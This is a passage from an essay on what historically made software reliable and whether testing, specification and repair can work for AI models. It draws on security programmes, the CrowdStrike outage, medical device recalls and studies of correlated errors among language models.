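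This is some evidence that insurers can price a rare disaster with little data. But a reactor may run for decades with much the same design, and a government agency inspects it too. AI developers replace their models within months, so an insurer would have much less time to learn about each one.

Trout would prefer developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each developer would then help pay for the others' disasters, which would give it a reason to object to the risks they take. The members would also know the technology better than any outside insurer. But there would be only a few of them, and they might all prefer weak rules to strict ones that slowed them down. If developers didn't form a mutual, the government could require them to carry catastrophe cover and ban captive insurers that serve only the company that owns them. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning,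 has also called for compulsory liability insurance.

The usual precedent for covering losses too large for any insurer is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each American nuclear operator carries private insurance, the operators jointly fund a second layer of cover, and the federal government backs both. A July 2026 report by AIUC, insurers and researchers from several organisations, including Anthropic and OpenAI, outlined a version for AI. This scheme would have about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions.

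In a $1 trillion disaster, a $30 billion fund would pay for 3 per cent of the harm. Taxpayers or victims would bear nearly all the rest. Free government cover for the worst outcomes would give developers less reason to prevent them. The July report warned that the US terrorism insurance scheme had worked like a subsidy in this way. CSIS proposes preparing a backstop but withholding it until better data on losses exist.

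AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* suggests borrowing a cheaper part of the terrorism scheme. The government would describe possible AI catastrophes in detail, and insurers would estimate what each would cost them. These exercises could reveal cover that insurers didn't know they were providing, but they wouldn't show how likely each catastrophe is.

The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI would prove exaggerated. They noted that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a separate market to develop, as one did for cyber risk. They may well be right that businesses will be able to buy cover. But the cyber market grew for two decades while insurers did little to reward better security.

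In comments to California's working group on frontier AI, Weil and Arnold (2025) argued that insurance probably won't work without liability, because a company that doesn't have to pay for the harm it does has little reason to insure against it. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that liability and insurance together would be enough, and want the government to require audits, tests and incident reports.

CSIS also proposes improving incident data through a national database modelled on the one to which American pilots report near misses. Companies would report routine incidents voluntarily, with their names removed, but the law would require them to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. CSIS also supports licensing independent verifiers so that insurers can check customers' claims about safety. Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored the CSIS report, developed this idea. Connecticut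 will be able to license up to five verifiers from July 2027, but companies can choose whether to use them.

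## Market concentration and the power of buyers

Shared software worries insurers, but it also lets the supplier fix a fault once for everybody. People who credit market concentration with making software reliable add that a large supplier can afford more testing. Suppose thorough testing of an operating system costs $100 million a year. A supplier with 100 million customers can cover that with $1 from each. If ten suppliers split those customers equally, each must charge $10 per customer for the same testing or do a tenth as much. A large supplier also loses more money when customers leave, provided they have an alternative to switch to.

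### Microsoft's security programme

In January 2002 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, sent staff a memo calling for "trustworthy computing". The Nimda worm had spread through Windows computers the previous autumn, and a major vulnerability had been found in Windows XP within months of its release. *When software development produces a lemon, make lemonade* (Route Fifty, 2014) says growing dissatisfaction with such failures prompted the memo. Microsoft sent most of its developers on a month-long course in secure programming, and work on Windows Server 2003 almost stopped (Redmond Channel Partner, 2003).

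*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes the process that grew out of this effort. Designers work out what an attacker might want from each component and how they could reach it. Programmers run static analysers and fuzzers, review each other's code, and switch off features that few customers need. A security team from outside the product group reviews the result before release. Other firms already used most of these methods, so if market pressure helped, it did so by getting Microsoft to pay for them.

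Microsoft compared the number of security bulletins it issued before and after the change. For SQL Server, a database, and Exchange, an email server, it counted bulletins before and after the release of a service pack, a bundle of fixes that included the results of the security work.

| Product | Periods compared | Bulletins before | Bulletins after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows Server (critical or important bulletins) | First 320 days of the 2000 and 2003 versions | 40 | 9 |
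| SQL Server 2000 | 15 months before and after the service pack | 13 | 3 |
| Exchange 2000 | 21 months before and after the service pack | 7 | 1 |

The size of the improvement in Windows depends on the measure. Bulletins fell by 78 per cent, but one bulletin can cover several vulnerabilities. Microsoft (2005) reported a 63 per cent fall in critical or important vulnerabilities over the first year, and the National Research Council committee put the fall in critical ones at about half. Microsoft also had no severity scale when it released Windows 2000, so it rated that version's bulletins in hindsight.

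The other two comparisons are weaker, because they compare an ageing product with the same product when it was newer. If vulnerabilities disappeared at the rate Google assumed for Android, then even without a security programme, 13 bulletins would fall to about 8 over the next 15 months, and 7 to 3 or 4 over 21 months. The actual numbers were lower, but they are small. Lipner and Howard thought it premature to make conclusive claims. I would still be surprised if a drop from 40 to 9 were only luck.

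Microsoft's dominance may have made the programme possible, since few firms could afford to stop work on a major product. But Windows had been dominant for years without such a programme, so dominance can't be the whole explanation. Microsoft also faced a serious rival in the server market, Linux. Microsoft's *When It Comes to Protection from Vulnerabilities, Process Trumps “Many Eyes”* says buyers of server systems often rate security as their most important consideration. This is a seller's claim, but if true, it would help explain why Microsoft started with its server products.

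### From installed programs to cloud services

Customers who run a program on their own computers are often slow to install fixes. According to Verizon data in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026), companies took a median of 43 days to patch critical bugs in 2025, up from 32 the year before. One attacker built a working attack nine hours after a flaw became public.

The delay varies greatly by supplier. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* found that organisations fixed half of their vulnerabilities in Google and Microsoft products within 22 days, but took over 900 days to do the same for SAP and Linux software. Good update systems at large suppliers probably explain part of the difference. Managers may also be reluctant to interrupt SAP's programs, which run companies' accounts and orders.

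A cloud supplier runs its software on its own computers, so it can install a fix for every customer without waiting for them to act, which improves reliability. This improvement came as customers moved to a few large cloud services, but it doesn't require a concentrated market, because a small cloud firm can update its own servers just as quickly.

### Competition and the speed of patches

The same vulnerability often appears in several suppliers' products. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) used such cases to study whether competition makes suppliers release patches sooner. It compared flaws that affected different numbers of suppliers, and separated direct rivals from suppliers in other markets. The presence of either kind made a supplier patch faster. A rival's quick patch makes a slow supplier look bad, and any supplier's patch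 can reveal the flaw to attackers.

An earlier version, *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005), estimated that competition brought patches forward by 52 days and possible disclosure by 24. It also found that a supplier with 10 per cent more sales of a product released a patch about 2.5 days earlier, which supports the argument for large suppliers. So a big firm with rivals should patch fastest. But a quick patch may be faulty, and patching speed doesn't measure how many flaws the product had to begin with.

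*The effect of competition intensity on software security* (Jo, 2017) found the opposite for web browsers. Suppliers took an average of 100 days to patch the 586 vulnerabilities studied from 2007 to 2016, and they released patches about 5 days sooner for each fewer rival in the market. Three quarters of the vulnerabilities were in Internet Explorer, so the result may mostly describe Microsoft.

Jo's explanation is that browsers are free, so suppliers compete on quality, and each can win more users by improving when there are fewer rivals. In Jo's model, *n* suppliers each choose a level of security proportional to

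√((1 − *B*)(*n* − 1)) / *n*,

where *B* is the share of users who will never switch. A monopolist provides no security at all, because its users have nowhere to go. If everyone is willing to switch, the level is 0.5 with two suppliers and 0.4 with five. But if half the users never switch, two suppliers provide only 0.35, less than five suppliers whose users are all free to leave. The willingness of customers to leave can therefore matter more than the number of suppliers. Jo's data also suggest that having fewer rivals helps less when one supplier dominates, though only one of the two statistical methods gave a clear result.

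Publicity had a bigger estimated effect on patching speed than the number of rivals did. Patches came about 50 days sooner when information about the flaw became public on schedule. Some of this association may come from patches prompting publicity, because researchers often publish once a patch is out.

Competition may also affect how many bugs a product has at release. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) uses a theoretical model to show that a monopolist releases a product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. With two competitors, the firm with the more valuable product releases it earlier, with more bugs, and then spends more on patches. Customers may be better off with the early version if its failures are mild and the supplier can fix them.

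### One operating system and one faulty update

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned in *CyberInsecurity* that computers everywhere could fail at once, before even a fast patch could help, because Windows made up 94 per cent of consumer sales in the United States. They compared Windows to a single crop that one disease can destroy. A backup computer protects against random faults, but if it has the same vulnerability as the main one, the same worm can disable both. Customers also found it hard to switch because their documents and colleagues depended on Microsoft Office. Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should run more than half the computers in a government or a critical industry.

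They also argued that Windows should have 15 to 35 times as many flaws as its competitors, because it had four to six times as much code and they assumed that flaws increase with the square of a program's size. That estimate is probably far too high, since defects in Hopkins and Hatton's data grew only slightly faster than code, which would suggest four to seven times as many. A trade association that had opposed Microsoft in antitrust cases published the report, though the association said it and the authors had reached their conclusions independently.

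The argument about shared failure doesn't depend on those numbers. Microsoft later acted on a version of it. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that Geer lost a job after the warning appeared, and that three years later Microsoft announced code-scrambling for Windows Vista. Scrambling makes copies of the same program differ, so an attack that works on one copy may fail on another.

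CrowdStrike's outage on 19 July 2024 showed that a shared system can fail without an attacker. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) explains that its security program expected 20 input fields and the update supplied 21. The program read past the memory it was supposed to use, which crashed Windows. Earlier tests missed the mismatch partly because they allowed any value in the 21st field, according to The Hacker News (2024). The July update was the first to look for a particular value there.

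This was a common-cause failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a component or a flaw. Suppose a hospital has a main computer and a backup, and each is down for one hour in 1,000. If they fail independently, both will be down together for one hour in a million. If half of each computer's downtime comes from faults that hit both at once, both will be down together for about one hour in 2,000, or 500 times as much.

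Using a mix of operating systems would have helped. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* notes that computers running Linux or macOS didn't use the faulty file and kept working. But a hospital that ran its laboratory on Linux and its admissions desk on Windows would still have had trouble admitting patients, unless the laboratory's computers could take over admissions. It would also have had to maintain two systems to protect itself from a rare event.

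The outage did not require a monopoly either. The 8.5 million computers that crashed were under 1 per cent of the billion or so that Microsoft's error service covered, but many belonged to airlines and hospitals. Ten days later, about 99 per cent of the Windows machines running CrowdStrike's software were back online, according to the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* (2024) describes how the company then changed its process to release such updates in stages.

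### Large buyers that set terms

A large buyer can demand better software however many suppliers the market has. The US Department of Defense used the CMM to do this, and the customer in Harter and colleagues' study checked its supplier's defect reports, but an ordinary Windows user could do neither.

To influence a supplier, buyers need enough expertise to know what to ask for, and the supplier has to need their business. A government that buys half of a contractor's output can insist on seeing its test results. It has less power over a company with hundreds of millions of other customers, unless it can also change the law. Aviation is unusual in having a few experienced suppliers and a regulator that can keep their products out of use, so we can't tell from its record what buyers would achieve alone.

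### Whether different AI models make the same mistakes

Buyers who worry about depending on one AI developer can use models from several. This protects them from an outage at one developer, but much less from wrong answers if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In a larger set of 349 models, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

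Some of this agreement may be harmless. If the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong. Models may also agree because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, to people as well as models, but those are the mistakes a second model is needed to catch.

Shared errors can also affect people who never chose a model. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers chose independently, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer ranked applicants with a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none. Part of that difference may be due to some applicants being unsuited to the job, rather than to the models' shared mistakes.

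Asking many models to vote doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but a user would have had to know which one to believe.

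*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Those models are now old, and the measure exaggerates the problem. Three forecasters who correctly gave every coin toss a 50 per cent chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors, because all three would have the same error on each toss.

Choosing models from different families seems to reduce shared errors only a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on true and false claims. They read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The correlation between two models' errors fell from 0.36 within a family to 0.26 across families, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per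 cent. When they read the verdicts another way, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

The reason is that accuracy matters too. If each model accepts a share *p* of false claims and their errors have correlation *ρ*, both will accept a share

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

Suppose two models each accept 20 per cent of false claims. If the correlation between their errors falls from 0.36 to 0.26, the share of false claims that both accept falls from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but each model's error rate falls to 15 per cent, that share falls to 6.8 per cent. A buyer might therefore do better with two accurate models from one family than with two weaker ones from different families.

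More careful selection can do somewhat better. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured how differently 38 models construct their answers to open-ended questions. Groups of five models chosen for diversity on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other groups of similar ability. This reduction is useful, but far smaller than independent failures would give. The result also comes from question-and-answer tests, and agents that can act together may fail together in other ways.

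### AI developers and their customers

Only a few developers make the leading AI models in late 2026, and customers mostly use them as cloud services. A developer can therefore replace a faulty model for everyone at once, though the new model may have faults of its own. The best open-weight models, which are some months behind, give customers an alternative if a developer raises its prices or shuts down a service. But the developer of an open-weight model can't update copies that people have already downloaded, so faults will remain in those copies as they do in unpatched Windows computers.

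The leading AI developers compete strongly, and new models sometimes come out only weeks apart. This looks like the competitive case in *Sell First, Fix Later*, where companies release early and make frequent corrections. Early release may suit customers who want a better writing assistant, but releasing a model is a bad way to discover that it can break into other people's computers.

Many businesses can switch developers fairly easily, because they send text to a model and get text back. In Jo's model, this should push developers to improve whatever quality customers care about. But customers have to be able to see the difference. A business that uses one AI model to grade others can be misled. Kim and colleagues found that the grader overrated models less accurate than itself, marking their wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistakes. Customers also have little reason to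 leave a developer over harm to somebody else, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

Two examples suggest what business buyers will accept. JPMorgan's clients bear the losses from its AI agent, and the insurer Munich Re provides the guarantee when its policy covers an AI system's error rate. Neither example shows how most businesses choose a model, or whether a developer would lose many sales by refusing to promise a maximum error rate.

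A large buyer such as a government could refuse to buy a model unless its developer reported failures promptly and let outside experts test it on the government's own work. It could also insist on a second supplier, as Geer and colleagues wanted for operating systems, but it would need to test both models on the same tasks to find out how often they were wrong about the same things.

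## Which driver did most: weighing the evidence

The seven drivers work at different points. Inspections, compilers and updates act on the software itself, by keeping defects out, removing them or limiting the damage. Liability, insurance, certification and markets mostly work by getting firms to adopt such methods, so the same gain in reliability can have both a direct and an indirect cause.

Suppose 100 firms each write a program with 1,000 defects, and code review would remove half of them. If 40 firms review their code, customers receive 80,000 defects in total. If the threat of lawsuits persuades another 20 firms to start, the total falls to 70,000. Reviews have removed 30,000 defects, and the threat of lawsuits was partly responsible for removing 10,000 of those. Adding the two effects together would count those 10,000 defects twice.

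An indirect driver has to change what firms do, and that change has to improve reliability. Either step can fail. Cyber insurers' questionnaires often left companies' behaviour unchanged, and a standard can make every firm adopt a method that doesn't work. Crediting an indirect driver with a gain therefore requires evidence for both steps.

### Four tests

A cause has to come before the gain it explains. The gain should also appear where the cause was present and not where it was absent, and more of the cause should usually bring more of the gain. It should also be possible to explain step by step how the cause works. The main gain to explain here is the one that puzzled Hoare, that very large programs were running with tolerable failure rates by the mid-1990s, but the later improvements in Windows and Android count too.

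The table rates evidence as "strong" when it comes from comparisons that leave few other explanations, "moderate" when there is a plausible rival explanation, and "weak" when it is scarce or contradictory.

| Driver | Before the gain? | Gain with it and not without it? | More of it, more gain? | Mechanism known? | Verdict | Evidence for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disciplined development | Reviews and defect logs were; maturity levels came too late | Partly: inspected code had fewer errors | Yes, at one large supplier | Yes | Important, especially on large projects | Moderate |
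| Certification | Yes, in aviation | Mixed: good record for aircraft, poor for medical devices and security products | Unclear | Partly | Helped where a regulator could investigate and refuse approval | Weak |
| Tools and languages | Types and structured programming were; Rust and most proofs came later | Yes, for the errors each tool targets | Yes, in Android | Yes | Main cause of the fall in memory-safety flaws; some part in the earlier gain | Strong for memory safety, weak for the earlier gain |
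| Repair in use, with safety margins | Yes | Mostly | Yes, with shrinking returns | Yes | Probably did most to reduce failures per use | Moderate |
| Liability | Courts rarely applied it | No: consumer software improved without it | Hardly tried | In theory | Small effect so far | Moderate |
| Insurance | No | No | No: most premiums ignored security | In theory | Almost no effect on software makers | Moderate |
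| Market concentration and large buyers | Sometimes, but Windows was dominant for years before its security improved | Mixed | Studies conflict | Partly | Helped to pay for other methods | Weak |

Repair in use ranks first because it passes all four tests reasonably well and, together with safety margins, can explain how programs with thousands of defects kept working. The evidence for it is only moderate because the products that received the most failure reports usually also had the most money and the best tools. Windows also got a new core during the period when its reliability improved tenfold.

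Certification does not clearly pass the third test. By Rushby's count, Level A of the 2012 aviation standard adds only two objectives and some independent checks to Level B, although the tolerated failure rate is a hundred times lower. Aircraft software also fails too rarely for anyone to compare the top levels directly.

### Consumer software, aircraft and medical devices

The drivers differed across three kinds of software. Consumer software improved with little liability and almost no certification, but its faults were fixed quickly. Aircraft software had strict certification, independent investigation of failures and an excellent record. Medical device makers had a regulator and faced injury claims, yet their software showed no visible improvement in reliability. Rushby thinks certification seems to work for aircraft, trains and nuclear power, but "maybe not so well for medical devices".

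Recall data fit that doubt. In the FDA's study of 1992 to 1998, faulty software caused 7.7 per cent of device recalls. *Evidence-based clinical engineering* summarises later work by Alemzadeh and colleagues on 5,294 recalls from 2006 to 2011. Software bugs caused 64 per cent of the 1,210 recalls that involved computers, or about 15 per cent of all the recalls. For 2011 alone, the FDA put software's share at 24 per cent, according to FDAnews. MedTech Intelligence's *Trends in Medical Device Recalls* reports that by 2018 software had been the leading cause for eleven quarters in a row.

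The rise may only reflect the growing amount of software in devices, and the share also depends on how researchers classify causes. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, examined 43,100 recalls of devices cleared through the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Only 3,715 (9 per cent) had an official cause that named software. That count excludes any software flaws filed under "device design", the official cause of another 14 per cent.

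Chen and colleagues also report that software caused 39 per cent of recalls among "software-related devices". That figure means little, because they chose those recalls partly by searching the stated cause for the word "software". Their figure for AI devices is sounder, because the FDA drew up the list of devices. Software caused 75 of the 162 recalls in that group, or 46 per cent, and makers were still investigating another 37. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* puts the share at 75 per cent, based on 113 recalls of 40 devices. That share includes problems such as scans that the software lost or sent to the wrong patients. None of these studies gives failures per hour of use, which a comparison with aircraft would need.

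Medical devices were also slower to repair than consumer software. *Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices* covers 523 recalls between 2002 and 2010 whose stated reason was software. The remedy included a software upgrade in 428 of them, but only 13 notices said customers could get it online. For most of the highest-risk recalls, the maker had to send someone to the hospital or have the device shipped back.

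Reports also moved slowly in the other direction. In July 2011 one of the researchers told the FDA about a vulnerability in a defibrillator, and the report took nine months to appear in the agency's public database. Windows users, by contrast, could get a fix within days. Slow repair may therefore partly explain why medical devices had a weaker record. But faster updates might also have done harm, since maintenance had introduced most of the software defects behind the recalls of the 1990s.

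The three cases show that software can improve without much liability or certification, and that regulators and lawsuits are not enough on their own. They can't show how much each driver contributed, because aircraft makers also had more experience, fewer products and better accident investigators than most makers of medical devices.

### Studies that compare methods directly

A fairer comparison applies several methods to the same software, as *Comparing Bug Finding Tools with Reviews and Tests* (Wagner, Jürjens and colleagues, 2017) did with five Java projects, four of them at the telecommunications company O2 Germany. Of the 769 defects counted, static analysers found 76 per cent, reviewers 20 per cent and testers 4 per cent. But 613 of the defects only made the code harder to read or change. Of the 63 that crashed the program or made it do the wrong thing, the analysers found 12, reviewers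 26 and testers 25.

Even this understates what reviews can do, because the reviewers saw only one project of about 3,000 lines, while the tools ran on all five projects, about 123,000 lines in total. The tools date from around 2005, and two thirds of their warnings were false. Several projects were already in use, so earlier tests had probably removed many defects that testers would otherwise have found.

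More recent work on security found a similar reversal. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) tested four methods on OpenMRS, a medical records system with almost 4 million lines of code. Static analysers found the most vulnerabilities, but people who explored the system by hand found more of the severe ones. Each method found some vulnerabilities that the others missed. The manual methods found about as many vulnerabilities per hour as the automated ones, or more, whereas an earlier study of smaller systems had found the tools faster.

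Other researchers start from known defects and ask what would have prevented them. In *Rust for Linux*, Li, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) examined 240 vulnerabilities found over four years in Linux device drivers. Rewriting the drivers in Rust would have been enough to eliminate 82 of them, or 34 per cent. Another 113 would have been eliminated only if programmers had also followed particular practices, such as checking explicitly for numbers that grow too large. The remaining 45 would still have been there. Preventing nearly half of these vulnerabilities would therefore have required both the language and the programmer's discipline, so for those it makes little sense to ask which would have done more.

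System design can also prevent or contain attacks. Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018), in *The Jury Is In*, studied critical Linux vulnerabilities and estimated their effect on a system with a very small kernel and other services in separate compartments. According to a summary of the work, microkerneldude's *microkernels really do improve security* (2018), this separation alone would have eliminated 33 of the 112 vulnerabilities they could analyse, or 29 per cent. A mathematically proved kernel such as seL4 would have raised that to about 40 per cent. Heiser (2018), *OS Structure vs Security*, reports that 96 per cent would no longer have been critical. Heiser helped to create seL4 and so has an interest in the result, but it also fits the experience of Tandem and the telephone companies that a good design can tolerate defects nobody has found.

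But safety margins need their own tests. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) examined 198 randomly chosen failures that users had reported in five systems that spread data across many computers. Simple tests of the error-handling code would have prevented most of the catastrophic failures, in which most or all users lost service or data. A small static checker would have prevented over 30 per cent of the catastrophic failures. Its rules were derived from some of these same failures, so it was bound to do well on them. But in nine systems it also found 143 bugs and bad practices that developers then confirmed or fixed.

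General-purpose checkers do less well. *How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?* (2019) reports that SpotBugs, a popular checker for Java, found about 12 per cent of a large set of simple bugs, but only on its most sensitive setting, which produced more than 200 million warnings. In an earlier study, three such checkers together found 4.5 per cent of bugs.

Studies of what a method would have prevented tend to overstate its benefits, since they assume that people use it properly. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) gives the example of a British government scheme for basic security. Its controls would have at least partly blocked 98.5 per cent of the relevant vulnerabilities, but only if companies installed every patch promptly, which many don't. Similarly, the estimate for Rust leaves out any new defects that programmers would introduce while rewriting the drivers.

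*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* draws 128 estimates of how security measures relate to harm from 18 studies of real organisations. Reducing the number of ways into a system ranked first among the measures, and installing patches quickly ranked second. In one insurer's data, companies running software that its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim. These findings are good evidence that repair is valuable, though they concern how customers installed fixes, not how well suppliers wrote them. Insurers produced much of the data but didn't test whether insurance made their customers safer.

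### Skilled people and safety culture

The main objection to any such ranking is that careful, skilled people may be the real cause, since they both write good software and adopt good methods. The National Research Council committee thought aviation's excellent record was probably due in large part to a culture of attention to detail and aversion to risk. It added that much of the benefit of the aviation standard might come from the culture its demands create. Graydon and Holloway suggest that a standard may teach developers good habits even if nobody checks whether they comply.

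Security data show why this objection is serious. In one study that *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* covers, 69 per cent of ransomware victims that used multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81 per cent of those that didn't. Multi-factor authentication doesn't help a company restore its files, so the companies that used it were probably better run in other ways. It cut break-ins to individual Microsoft accounts by 99 per cent. But when a broker compared whole organisations, it had the weakest effect of eleven controls, probably in part because many organisations applied it inconsistently.

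Experience alone doesn't seem to explain good software, at least on small tasks. *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering* (Shrikanth, Nichols et al., 2020) used records from 1,356 developers who had done the same ten programming exercises. Developers with more years of experience were no faster and had no fewer defects. But each exercise took about an afternoon and came with the formulas and test cases. Experience may matter much more when someone has to work out what a hospital needs from its software or how to divide a million lines of code. Years of experience are also a poor measure of skill.

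The exercises came from the Personal Software Process, a course in which programmers plan their work, record their own defects and review their code before testing it. Because the same people do the early and late exercises, differences in talent can't explain an improvement. *A training process for improving the quality of software projects* (2017) cites data from Watts Humphrey, who devised the course, showing that defects fell from 116.4 per thousand lines in the first exercise to 48.9 in the tenth. Defect density did not differ significantly between Ada, C and C++. *Improving Software Developer's Competence* (2013) reports that defect density fell by a factor of 1.85 for 58 students and by a median factor of 1.5 in earlier data on 298 engineers.

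Process probably helped here, but the trainees were also practicing on similar exercises, and the figures count mistakes they recorded themselves. Nichols works for the institute that runs the course. The results provide little evidence about failures in finished products.

Comparisons within one team are better evidence against a pure culture explanation, because culture can't easily explain differences within the same team's work. The same careful group built the whole CompCert compiler, yet testers found bugs only in its unproved parts. Android's developers rolled back their Rust changes less often than their C++ ones.

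Safety culture is also best thought of as an indirect driver, because careful engineers prevent crashes by questioning requirements, inspecting code, and investigating near misses. Like liability and certification, it may explain why firms use good methods. It might well be the most important of the three in aviation, but nobody has measured its effect well enough to say.

### How the ranking depends on the software and the measure

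Repair in use can't be the main driver of reliability for every kind of software. An airline can't wait for crashes to reveal defects, so aircraft software depends more on requirements analysis, independent checks and the study of minor incidents. In a large system built for one customer, few users will run into each defect, so disciplined development matters more. In telephone exchanges, safety margins such as the automatic repair of corrupted tables may have improved reliability more than anything else.

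Programming languages rank higher among the drivers for security than for reliability overall. The National Research Council committee attributed only a tiny proportion of software failures to coding errors, but it made an exception for security vulnerabilities, the overwhelming majority of which are in the code. A safer language can prevent many of these vulnerabilities, but it won't prevent harm from a radiotherapy program that correctly implements the wrong requirement.

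The choice of measure can reverse a ranking even for a single product. Suppose a new checking tool removes 500 defects that each cause a failure once in 1,000 years, while a repair team removes 5 defects that each cause a failure every week. The tool removed 100 times as many defects, but the repair team prevented 520 times as many failures, at 260 a year compared with one every two years. But if an attacker could have triggered any of those 500 defects at will, the tool may have been more valuable.

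## Whether a model can be specified, tested and repaired as code can

Compilers, static analysers and updates work on code that people wrote and can read. A trained model has no such code at its core, so people disagree about whether the same methods can make AI reliable. Sceptics point out that nobody can check a model's billions of numbers against a design, or correct one of them as a programmer corrects a line of code. Optimists reply that engineers can run, measure and retrain a model without reading it, on a scale that no earlier technology allowed.

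These methods relied on four conditions when applied to code: people could state what the program should do, a test gave the same result every time, a programmer could find the fault when a test failed, and the programmer could repair it without breaking anything else. Ordinary software often fell short on all four, so a model doesn't have to meet them perfectly to do as well.

### Stating what a model should do

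*The Use of Formal Methods*, a book chapter on safety-critical software, proposes that requirements for such software be unambiguous, precise, consistent and, in a limited sense, complete. Its example is a rule against shutting the stable door after the horse has bolted. The rule is ambiguous if the stable has two doors, and imprecise about a horse that has started to run but is still inside. Requirements are complete in the chapter's sense if they settle every dangerous case that can be described in their own terms, such as whether to shut the door before the horse bolts. They can't cover a poisonous lubricant on the hinges if they have no term for lubricants.

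A general-purpose model takes requests in ordinary language, so its developer would have to write rules for every dangerous case that ordinary language can describe, which no developer can do. It is also unclear what counts as a failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline's agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check. The caller was the customer, so nobody was harmed, but an impostor could use the same gap. The paper concludes that the classical definition of reliability doesn't yet fit AI agents, because it assumes an agreed meaning of failure, a known pattern of use and stated operating conditions.

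People also leave things out of a specification because they don't know they want them. Shaw recalls a chemical company that moved its plant's monitoring to a central control room. The company got less control than it expected, because experienced operators had been noticing new smells and sounds as they walked around the plant. Nobody had listed smells as a requirement, and a model trained on the plant's records would miss them too.

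Most ordinary software never had a complete specification either, so the lack of one does not set models apart. Shaw argues that engineers usually work until a result is good enough for its purpose, and that they should demand more confidence as failures become more serious and people become less likely to notice them. A developer can also write precise rules for a model that does a narrow job, such as handling refunds, without defining good behaviour in every situation.

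Even narrow rules take a lot of work to write and check. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI audited 138 problems from a leading test of coding ability and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent, although specialists had already screened them. For their own test, Vrdoljak and colleagues had engineers write 100 tasks for codebases they knew. Each automatic grader had to give the task author's solution full marks and the unchanged code zero. For 35 tasks the grader also had to accept a different valid solution, and for 30 it had to reject a cheat, such as code that recognises the test inputs. This is good practice, but it covers only 100 tasks. In Harter's study, better process reduced severe development defects much less when requirements were ambiguous, and most requests to a general-purpose model are more ambiguous than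 a software contract.

### Running the same test twice

A programmer who reruns a regression test expects the same result unless the code has changed. A model usually picks each word partly at random. Developers can often turn this randomness off. Rabanser and colleagues did so wherever they could, but their results still varied.

One cause is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 differs very slightly from 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). A busy server may group its calculations differently from one minute to the next, and a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model chooses. The rest of the answer then builds on that word. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports repeated runs of 50 agent tasks under the same conditions. Results varied on 18 per cent of tasks for the steadiest model and 46 per cent for the least steady.

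Variation alone doesn't make testing impossible. Engineers can repeat a test and report a success rate, and a developer can keep the calculations in a fixed order, though the model then runs more slowly. Some ordinary software faults are also intermittent, as Gray found at Tandem.

It is harder to know what a passed test covers in a model than in code. A programmer can read the code and see that two inputs follow the same path, so a test of one is evidence about the other. Nobody can do this reliably for a model. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 136 groups of four closely related questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. When one of the twelve best models failed in a group, it usually failed on only one question and answered the other three correctly every time. In one group,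 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, although its logic matched the others. Passing three versions of a question is therefore weak evidence that a model will pass the fourth.

### How many trials a low failure rate takes

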